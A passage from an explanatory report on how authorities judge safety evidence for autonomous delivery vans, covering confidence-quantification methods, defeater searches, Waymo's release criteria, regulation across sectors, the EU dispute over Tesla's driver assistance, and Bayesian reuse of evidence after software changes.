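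The network is useful here because it locates the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities were "plucked from the air", and in a real case someone would have to defend every one. If the person drawing the diagram leaves out an arrow between two items, the calculation may treat them as independent without any warning.

*Dempster–Shafer theory* allows for ignorance. An assessor might put 0.6 on "the van detects people in time", 0.1 on "it doesn't", and leave 0.3 unassigned. Belief in the first claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9 because the unassigned 0.3 could still favour it.

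The theory's original rule for combining evidence can give implausible results when sources conflict. Suppose a van clips a kerb. One engineer assigns 99% to a sensor fault and 1% to a map error, and another assigns 99% to a brake fault and 1% to a map error. The rule discards every combination in which they disagree, which leaves only the map error, so it assigns that 100% even though both engineers thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that the matter isn't settled.

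*Subjective logic* also keeps uncertainty separate, and it has a simple way of calculating it from test results. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, mainly want to update confidence during operation, but they start with an ordinary test. Their software detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. They add 2 to the total to represent the initial lack of evidence:

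- Belief = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.956
- Disbelief = 106 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.043
- Uncertainty = 2 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.001

The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, and it would be just as tiny if every picture showed a clean cone in sunshine. Herd and colleagues add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the data, but then the figure again depends on someone's judgement. Counting the same evidence more than once also makes the uncertainty too low. The vans' 120 clean runs give an uncertainty of 0.016, which would fall to 0.006 if the operator submitted them three times as independent evidence.

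### Whether to trust a confidence figure

In their study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve numerical methods. For each of nine methods, they found examples in which it gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not a suitable starting point.

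A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory gave a score of 0.80 to a safety claim that covered 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence on one hazard from good to very bad, the score fell only to 0.77. When they then merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.08. In a second method, which used a Bayesian network, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. A third method could give very high confidence to a hazard log compiled and checked by two incompetent engineers if they worked independently and had attended training.

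Graydon and Holloway also found very little validation. Most proposals offered one example with a believable answer. The main exceptions were an experiment with students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that a method would make assessments more accurate. They wanted evidence that different people get similar results, that harmless differences in how people write an argument don't change the answer much, and that low confidence goes with more accidents.

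Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because they calculate confidence only after checking the logic and resolving the defeaters. A hazard with very bad evidence would stop the case before anyone calculated an average. They also multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so a worthless hazard analysis would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing. They add that words can mislead too, as when people understood "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

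This is a good answer to most of the counterexamples, but it doesn't supply the missing validation, and Bloomfield and Rushby's method can, oddly, lower confidence when good evidence is added. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence that the two are independent and adequate, and end up with about 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the testing would be worth just as much if the other analysis merely repeated it.

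The choice of formula can also matter more than the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. If all three claims must be true and nobody knows how the doubts are related, a cautious estimate of confidence in the conclusion is 55%. If each claim is enough to support the conclusion on its own and the doubts are independent, the estimate is 99.7%. An authority can use such calculations to find weak steps and to see which assumptions matter, but it should not base its approval of the vans on a confidence figure passing a threshold.

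Qualitative review has its own problem, which is that reviewers often disagree. In the experiment Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same conclusion again, their answers typically changed by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two experts had rated defeaters that a language model wrote for a car's cruise control and for a protection system at CERN's particle collider. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts agreed on whether the cruise-control defeaters gave a good reason for doubt in 42 of 75 cases, slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most ratings are the same, as they were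 here, and two people are a very small sample. But 42 out of 75 is still poor agreement, and an authority that relies on one reviewer may get a different answer from another.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate the defeaters more consistently. It learned from the experts' ratings, so its ratings could be consistent and still wrong.

### Searching for counter-evidence

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be safe, and often their employer wants it approved. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who expects the vans to pass may investigate a failed run until she finds a fault in the test equipment, but never check the equipment after a pass. She hasn't lied, but the evidence in the file is now biased toward passing the vans. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety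 Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

The best defence is to make somebody responsible for arguing the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took the same approach. For the vans, the opposing team should start with records that nobody compiled to persuade a regulator, such as safety drivers' takeovers, repair logs and complaints from cyclists.

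Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how to record what such a search finds. Investigators either refute a defeater or confirm it. If they confirm it, the developers have to change the argument, and possibly the system, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that the next reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. The vans' record might include these entries:

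| Doubt | Investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the dummy earlier than it detects people in dark coats | Compare detection distances on city streets | Confirmed: it detects them up to 0.3 seconds later |
| The scoring script passes runs with missing data | Check every run against the video | Refuted |
| The hazard list omits electric scooters | Search accident records | Confirmed: list extended and tests added |
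| Someone may step out closer than a van can stop | Estimate how often from safety drivers' records | Accepted as a residual risk, with reasons |
| Remote staff may miss an alarm when they watch many vans | None yet | Open, so claims that depend on it are unsupported |

An authority should be suspicious if every entry is marked "refuted". It should also check the dates, because defeaters that the operator wrote after it had the answers show little about how hard anyone looked for them.

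### Closing a gap

The second step of the chain no longer holds because the doubt about dark coats was confirmed. At 50 km/h, a 0.3-second delay adds about 4.2 metres to the longest stopping distance, bringing it to 27.8 metres, which exceeds the limit.

The operator could *gather more evidence*, for example by testing with a dummy in a dark coat to learn whether the delay is always that long. The operator would learn more from a new kind of evidence than from another 120 runs with the old dummy, as the likelihood ratios show. But if the delay is real, more measurements won't fix it. The operator will have to improve the detector, and the new software will need its own tests.

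It could *narrow the claim* to adults in light clothing. The evidence would then support the claim, but the authority couldn't use that claim, because people in dark coats will still be on the streets. Narrowing works only if the narrower claim is enough for the decision.

*Restricting the role* is more promising. With the same delay and brakes, a van travelling at 40 km/h would stop in a little under 20 metres. If a few track runs confirm this calculation, the authority could limit the van to that speed while the operator works on the detector.

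Even when people can't prove an assumption, Hafver and colleagues allow it if there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect when it fails and respond. For example, the operator can assume that the cameras are aligned if an automatic check keeps any van with misaligned cameras in the depot, but it can't assume that pedestrians will wear bright colours.

The gap in the crash-rate claim is harder to close. The pilot's 1.2 million km support only a limit of 2.5 injury crashes per million km, five times the permitted rate, and only if the pilot's vans, streets and hours match the new role. The authority could consider this weaker claim for a smaller fleet. Ten vans at 2.5 crashes per million km would have an injury crash about every 267 days, the same as 50 vans at the permitted rate. The total harm to the city would be no greater, but someone crossing the road in front of one of the ten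 vans could face five times the risk.

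## Making the decision: reviewers, criteria and possible outcomes

The file doesn't support the operator's full request, but it may support a smaller one, and the authority has to decide which, if any. Before applying, the operator's own managers decided that the vans were ready. Every company makes that internal decision, and in some places nobody outside the company reviews the evidence before launch.

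### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it puts a new version of its driving system on the road. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
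| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its own check |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the software compares with a reference driver when someone else causes the danger |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
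| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| | Vulnerable road users | All the results on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists together |
| | High severity | Performance in situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Remaining problems | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
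| | Risk management | Risks still above "very low" after countermeasures, each with a deadline |
| | Field safety | Dangers that appear in service, some of which may require suspending it |

The engineering criteria cover dangers, such as a brake failure, that would show up too late in a crash rate. The driving criteria cover predictions of what will happen on the road, based partly on simulations of how near misses could have ended. The last group is for tracking known problems until someone has dealt with them. At least four of the twelve criteria, including system safety and risk management, cover whether people have done the work properly as well as how the car drives.

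An outside reviewer should check how scenarios are grouped in collision avoidance testing. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a good result in one scenario can offset a bad result in another. If the operator of the vans grouped pedestrians who cross in plain view with pedestrians who step out from between parked vehicles, good results with the first could hide bad results with the second.

Three tiers of people take part in the decision. Each criterion has an owner, who runs the tests or analysis, recommends targets and reports on each release. A steering committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the review and then formally decides whether to release the software.

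Failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others, although a single event has been enough to block a deployment in the past. The Board's overall judgement is qualitative, which is reasonable because there is no known way to combine a security weakness and a rate of awkward stops into one score. But an outsider who saw all twelve results couldn't work out whether the release should have passed, and the paper gives no numerical targets.

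All nine authors work for Waymo. The company chose the criteria, sets the targets, collects most of the data, makes the decision and applies for any permits it needs. A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks that team's work for bias, but they all have the same employer. The paper is useful evidence of how a company can organise this decision, but it can't show that any particular release deserved approval.

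### Who decides for road vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, though it can investigate them and order recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA does decide beforehand when a company wants an exemption from an existing standard. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by the association of American vehicle agencies, includes a temporary exemption for Zoox.

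Whether anyone outside the company examines the rest of the evidence therefore depends largely on the state. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, so its DMV had permits to suspend after the Cruise crash. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, safety cases are among the possible topics, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

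In the EU, a manufacturer needs *type approval* before it can sell a vehicle model. A national authority examines the model, and other EU countries normally accept the result. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving includes criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant situations and hazards. Type approval applies to the model, and each country can still regulate where and how the vehicles operate, so the vans might also need a local permit.

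The two UN texts adopted on 24 June 2026 have the same technical content but different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. It binds those that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers goods vehicles as well as passenger vehicles, so it would cover the vans. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

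Both texts require the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and to submit a safety case. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains that the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is sufficient. The type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while the other text allows a designated assessor to do so.

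The rules set no single performance figure, as Sidley points out about the draft, so much depends on the assessor's competence. During drafting, Switzerland's representative asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 would apply to authorities that only receive an approval from another country. The British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. This avoids repeating the work in dozens of countries, but if the granting authority makes a mistake, the others may not have the expertise to notice.

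Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to a government minister, who can authorise a vehicle that drives safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and if nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The delivery company would therefore need evidence about its own staff and procedures as well as about the vans.

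The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025, the government announced plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

### Aircraft, ships, medical devices and weapons

Other sectors ask for similar evidence but give the decision to different people.

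| Sector | Who decides | Main evidence | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the EU | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Design analysis, tests and records of how engineers selected data and trained the model | EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI, November 2025 |
| Ships | The country where the owner registers the ship | A description of planned operations, a risk assessment and tests | The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships |
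| Medical devices in the US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Laboratory and clinical data, or a comparison with a device already on sale | FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, January 2025 |
| US weapons | Senior defence officials | Realistic operational tests, software checks and legal review | Defense Department Directive 3000.09, January 2023 revision |

EASA's 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. It postpones the most advanced automation, in which the AI acts largely by itself. A company could use the proposal to prepare evidence for a system that advises a pilot, but not for one that replaces the pilot.

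The IMO chose to begin with a voluntary code. Under the timetable it agreed in 2025, it would adopt the code in May 2026, and a mandatory version would take effect in 2032, after several years of experience. The code keeps a human master responsible for the ship, even if the master works on shore. Evidence about an autonomous ship therefore has to cover the control centre and its communication links, much as the vans' file has to cover the remote staff.

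The FDA requires more evidence for devices that pose more risk. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer can show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This evidence is comparative, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the older device is safe. New types of device and the riskiest devices need a fuller review.

The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and the department repeats the review at the same level before anyone uses the weapon in the field. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles while a person supervises. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

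As at Waymo, the people who decide belong to the organisation that wants the system. But the first review takes place before the department has spent most of the money, so a refusal is easier to accept than it would be for a company that had already bought 50 vans.

### Choosing between refusal and approval

Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a decision about how to deploy the system as well as whether to deploy it. Waymo's Safety Board can exclude certain conditions, such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the total distance driven, and allow more driving in some cities than in others. An outside authority can use the same controls. Its main options are:

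- **Refusal** is right when the authority knows of a serious danger that no practical restriction would remove, or when it can't trust the file, for instance because the operator deleted its failed runs.
- **A limited trial** makes sense when the trial can answer the remaining questions and the possible harm in the meantime is acceptably small.
- **Staged expansion** lets the fleet grow as evidence accumulates, in steps that the authority sets beforehand.
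- **Approval with conditions** is suitable when the evidence already supports the claim as long as a restriction holds, such as no driving in snow.

A trial differs from a conditional approval mainly in what happens if nobody acts. A trial ends on a fixed date unless the operator presents good enough results, while a conditional approval continues until the authority finds a reason to stop it. An authority with weak evidence should therefore prefer a trial, even if it would impose the same restrictions either way.

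The authority in the example can't approve all 50 vans. It instead allows ten vans to operate for 180 days, with an attendant in each who can stop it, and links every restriction to a specific doubt:

| Doubt | Restriction | What would justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| The software may detect people in dark coats 0.3 seconds late | A limit of 40 km/h, once track runs confirm the stopping distance | A better detector that passes new track tests |
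| Remote staff may miss alarms when they watch many vans | An attendant in each van | Trials in which staff respond in time while watching the planned number |
| The pilot supports a limit of only 2.5 injury crashes per million km | No more than ten vans | More driving without an injury crash |

The attendants would help with problems that develop slowly, such as a van edging into roadworks. They would be much less help if someone stepped out 10 metres ahead. At 40 km/h, a van covers about 11 metres in one second, so an attendant who needed a second to react would be too late. The authority has to rely on the lower speed to deal with that danger, and it shouldn't accept an attendant's presence as an answer to every hazard.

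The trial will reveal little about the crash rate. Ten vans would drive 270,000 km in 180 days. Even if their true rate were 2.5 injury crashes per million km, five times the permitted rate, they would have about a 51% chance of finishing without one:

270,000 km × 2.5 per million km = 0.675 expected crashes

e^−0.675 ≈ 51%

The operator should use the trial to study things that happen often enough to measure. It can count how often attendants intervene, compare detection distances for people in light and dark clothing, and record how quickly remote staff notice alarms. The authority should set the pass criteria for these measures before the first delivery.

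If the trial succeeds, the fleet could grow in stages. One cautious rule is to keep the fleet small enough that its total injury crash rate, calculated from the 95% upper limit, never exceeds the rate the authority would accept from 50 vans, which is one injury crash every 267 days. Running 50 vans would then require 6.0 million km without an injury crash, or 120,000 km per van. The pilot's 1.2 million km would be enough for ten vans.

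Ten vans would need 80 days to drive the extra 120,000 km that would justify an eleventh. As the fleet grew, each additional van would take less time to justify, down to about 16 days for the last. Reaching 50 vans would take about 1,320 days, or 3.6 years. If one injury crash occurred just as the fleet reached 20 vans, the upper limit would rise and the rule would allow only 12 vans.

This rule assumes that the pilot is comparable with the new service and that the software doesn't change in a way that matters. Driving with attendants should count only if the operator investigates what would have happened if the attendants hadn't intervened. The rule limits only the total harm to the city, so when the authority announces the trial, it should say that each of the first ten vans might pose a higher risk than it would accept from a van in the full fleet.

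The operator may reasonably object that 3.6 years is too long. It could ask for faster steps if it had strong evidence of another kind, such as better track results or a larger record from a comparable city. The 180-day trial alone would not justify faster steps.

### Checking the applicant's data

An outside reviewer usually depends on the applicant for most of the data. The authority could not repeat 10,000 simulated and physical runs, but it could check the raw logs of a random sample. If 2% of the runs were scored wrongly, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The applicant should submit the full list of runs before the authority draws the sample, so that the applicant can't edit the chosen logs first.

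Sampling can't reveal a run that is missing from the list. For the pilot, the authority could ask the other city's police and ambulance service about incidents involving the vans and check whether they all appear in the operator's records. It could also hire its own test house for a few of the most important track tests.

Independent reviewers still have to understand the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that this may get harder as AI tools make it easy to produce a long, well-organised safety case that nobody fully understands. In the past, people generally had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, but the authority can't count on that when the documents are AI-generated.

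The proposal has two parts. The first is a document that justifies the shared understanding behind the decision. It has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and uses simplifications that are "true enough" for this decision. It also has to show that the argument agrees with outside knowledge, or explain why it doesn't. For the vans, one simplification is that a dummy on a track behaves like a pedestrian.

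The second part is a statement in which decision makers claim to understand enough to decide, and back this up. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and the reasons for framing it that way. For each, decision makers have to show they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

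The head of the transport authority might have to answer questions like these:

- Explain: why does a pilot of 1.2 million km without an injury crash not establish the claim?
- Predict: what happens to the stopping distance if the software detects someone half a second late?
- Challenge: which assumption would you attack first if you wanted to stop the launch?
- Revise: what result during the trial would change your mind?

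Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They found that the analysis led to changes in the system, the safety argument and the decision. They also applied it to the argument of a book about extreme risks from AI. They designed the tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. There is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions, and an official could memorise the answers, especially if the staff who want the approval also write the questions.

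The idea is still worth using on a small scale. Asking four questions takes less than an hour, and if the person about to sign can't explain why the trial has only ten vans, it is better to find that out before the launch.

### Europe's dispute over Tesla's driver assistance

European countries are now arguing about how far they should rely on another authority's review of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. It is a driver assistance system, not an autonomous one. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, said when it announced its approval that the car "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. The evidence therefore has to cover the car and the driver together.

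RDW approved the system in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. The approval is provisionally valid in the Netherlands, and other countries may recognise it while the EU decides whether it should apply everywhere. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that five countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. By late November nearly a dozen had followed the Netherlands, and Italy was the most populous to begin a rollout, according to *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026).

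The Dutch authority has a substantial defence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs that RDW did itself on tracks and public roads. RDW checked how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. The assessment compared European test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, which is fairer than comparing new Teslas with all cars. RDW also requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

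RDW adds that nearly 40,000 cars equipped with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define "relevant", so nobody can calculate a crash rate from this. The distance is also too short to show anything about deaths, because at the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 0.16 deaths over that distance.

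The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked governments in June not to recognise the approval yet. In its letter to ministers, ETSC (2026) wanted public answers to four questions from someone other than Tesla:

1. Has anyone independent shown that the system improves safety and creates no new risks?
2. Did RDW examine the problems that American regulators are investigating, including cars running red lights and failing to warn drivers about impaired cameras?
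3. How do drivers behave after months of ordinary use?
4. Who would investigate a crash, given that Europe has no independent body for this?

The first question partly explains why the two sides disagree. RDW's legal task was to decide whether the system met the requirements, and it concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance. ETSC wants proof that the system makes roads safer, which is a higher standard than RDW had to apply. But RDW gave ETSC a reason to ask for that proof by saying that correct use makes "a positive contribution to road safety".

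ETSC's third question is the most difficult for RDW. Drivers may rely too heavily on such systems, a risk recognised in the UN rules published by the European Union. If the 24 million km were spread evenly across the cars, each had driven only about 600 km, which is too little to show how attentive people are after a year. The people who drove the test cars may also have been more careful than ordinary owners. Popa reports that in the United States NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers sleeping or not paying attention, though the videos don't show how common this is. Some owners fool the monitoring camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves.

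Outsiders can't examine the full assessment. According to Popa, it has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. RDW says that the file contains commercially sensitive information and that the law limits what it can release. RDW could probably publish more about its pass criteria and results without revealing how the software works, which would help governments decide whether to accept its judgement.

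Speeding was the other main dispute. Drivers could set the system to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h. Just Auto reports that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla dealt with this. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argued that the feature was illegal. Under pressure from several countries, Tesla reduced the maximum to 10% and tightened its monitoring of drivers, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). This supports having more than one reviewer, since the first approval had allowed a setting that other governments considered unacceptable.

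Support has since grown. Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France opposed the system in its earlier form, then announced its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour, and his ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

The member states did not vote at two earlier meetings and are due to meet again on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal reports that if they reject the system, the existing national approvals, including the Dutch one, will become invalid.

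## Reusing evidence after the system or its surroundings change

Suppose the operator finishes version 4.4 of the software during the ten-van trial, with a pedestrian detector retrained to recognise people in dark coats sooner. Most of the evidence in the file concerns version 4.3, so the authority has to decide how much of it still applies. It would face the same decision if the vans moved to another city or drove in winter for the first time.

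Keeping all the old evidence is risky, because kilometres driven with earlier versions can't reveal a fault that version 4.4 introduced. But discarding it all is also a poor answer. If the count of crash-free kilometres restarted at every update and the operator released one a month, even 50 vans would drive at most about 225,000 km on each version, and they need 6 million. The operator would also have a reason to put off repairs. The slow detection of dark coats is a critical flaw, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that once someone has found such a flaw, leaving the system alone can be more dangerous than updating it.

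### Tracing what a change affects

Engineers decide what to keep by *change impact analysis*. For the vans, it would have four steps:

1. List every difference between the old and new situations, including side effects. A larger detector might need more computing time, for example.
2. Trace which claims and evidence items depend on each difference.
3. Repeat or replace those items.
4. Test some things that should not have changed, in case the tracing missed a connection.

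The second step is much easier if the safety case already records which evidence supports which claim. For version 4.4, the result might look like this:

| Evidence item | Does it depend on the detector? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance once the brakes begin to act | No, if the brakes, tyres and load are the same | Keep it |
| Total stopping distance of 23.6 metres | Yes, because it includes the time the detector takes | Repeat the track runs |
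| The simulator's 1.7-metre margin | Yes, because the paired runs used the old detector | Repeat the pairs |
| Proof that a stop command overrides the driving software | Only if the update altered that part of the code | Check the code, then keep it |
| Trials of how many vans remote staff can watch | Possibly, because the new detector may raise more alarms | Compare the alarm rates |
| The pilot's 1.2 million km | Yes | Carry over part of it, if the authority can justify that |

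Bloomfield and colleagues advise planning this before the change, so that the operator doesn't discover afterwards that it can't produce the evidence it needs. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) goes further and says that a vehicle's safety argument should also support the claim that the vehicle will stay safe through later releases.

The tracing works fairly well for conventional software, because engineers can look up which parts of a program use the part they changed. It works badly for learned models, because retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once. The detector might then respond differently to any scene, including scenes with no dark coats. Bloomfield and colleagues list this as a defeater and suggest compensating with more testing, especially *regression tests*, which check that the new version still does what the old one did.

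An overall score isn't enough for this purpose. Suppose version 4.3 missed 200 people in 10,000 test images and version 4.4 misses only 150, but misses in the 100 images of wheelchair users have risen from two to eight. Chance might explain some of that rise, but the operator should investigate it before releasing the update. The authority can ask for a list of every case that the old version passed and the new one failed, which is harder to overlook than a small change in an average.

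The operator can also release the update in stages. If two of the ten vans used version 4.4 for two weeks, they would drive 4,200 km, which could be enough to reveal a common problem such as needless braking. The operator would also have to check that vans running different versions behave safely around each other during those two weeks.

Records can be reused only if they contain enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, all from one software version and one set of driving conditions. The log contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record only "four failures", and they show that even a cautious analysis of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The operator should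 therefore label its records with the software version, light, weather and type of failure from the first day, because it may not be able to reconstruct these details later.

### Starting from a few beliefs

Impact analysis can show the authority that the pilot record depends on the detector, but not how much the record still counts as evidence. Statisticians can assess that with a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

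Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, which spreads the assessor's belief over every possible failure probability, and then updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reasons to be 80% confident that a car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000, but no reasons for distributing the remaining 20% in any particular way. Software will accept a curve chosen for convenience, which may then affect the answer more than the evidence does.

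In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then reports the lowest confidence given by any prior that satisfies them. Suppose the 80% belief is the only one, and the claim is that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 1,000. The worst prior puts 80% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, one just above 1 in 1,000 is the most likely to produce a clean record.

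The first kind of car has a 98.0% chance of getting through 200 scenarios without a failure, and the second has an 81.9% chance. After 200 clean scenarios, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least:

(0.8 × 0.980) ÷ (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) ≈ 83%

### A car that drives from winter into summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on reusing operating records, apply the method to an unchanged car in an unchanged city. The car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old season and 9% in the new one. The assessor states three beliefs:

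- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000 in winter
- 80% confidence in the same limit for summer
- 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter

The claim is again that the system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and more winter driving beyond that adds little. In the paper's estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. This kind of answer is reasonable because it gives the old record some weight, but much less than new driving would have.

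It is only a numerical illustration. If the full van fleet has 400 encounters a day, as assumed, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters would mean one failure every two and a half days. The drop from 14% to 9% is also a reason to think that summer is safer, but someone still had to choose the 90% figure.

The results have a more serious problem, which is that they don't seem to be the worst case. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, had already solved this problem for the same kinds of belief. With the 2026 values, their solution gives the following prior, which satisfies all three beliefs:

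| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Starting probability | Chance of the clean record | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The claim is true in the first and last rows, so the confidence is 0.621 ÷ 0.733, or about 0.847. A guaranteed minimum can't be 0.899 if an allowed prior gives 0.847. Without the winter record, the same prior gives 0.827 instead of 0.844. The 2026 paper omits its proof, so it is hard to tell whether its figures rely on an unstated extra belief or are wrong. An authority should not rely on them until someone explains the difference.

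Because of the second row of the table, additional clean winter scenarios can eventually lower confidence. That row describes a car that is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer, and each clean winter scenario makes such a car more plausible. With this prior, confidence peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls. After 10,000, it is below 76%, lower than at the start.

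In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) trace this to how the third belief is stated. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, the remaining 10% could consist entirely of cases in which the car was excellent in winter. They replace this belief with a stronger one, *unconditional improvement*: whatever the true failure probability was in the old situation, there is 90% confidence that the new one is no worse. More clean winter driving then always helps, and with 200 clean summer scenarios the guaranteed confidence approaches about 91.5%.

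Without any summer driving, the limit would be 90%, which is the assessor's confidence in the improvement. A longer old record cannot make the argument stronger than the reasons for believing that things have not got worse.

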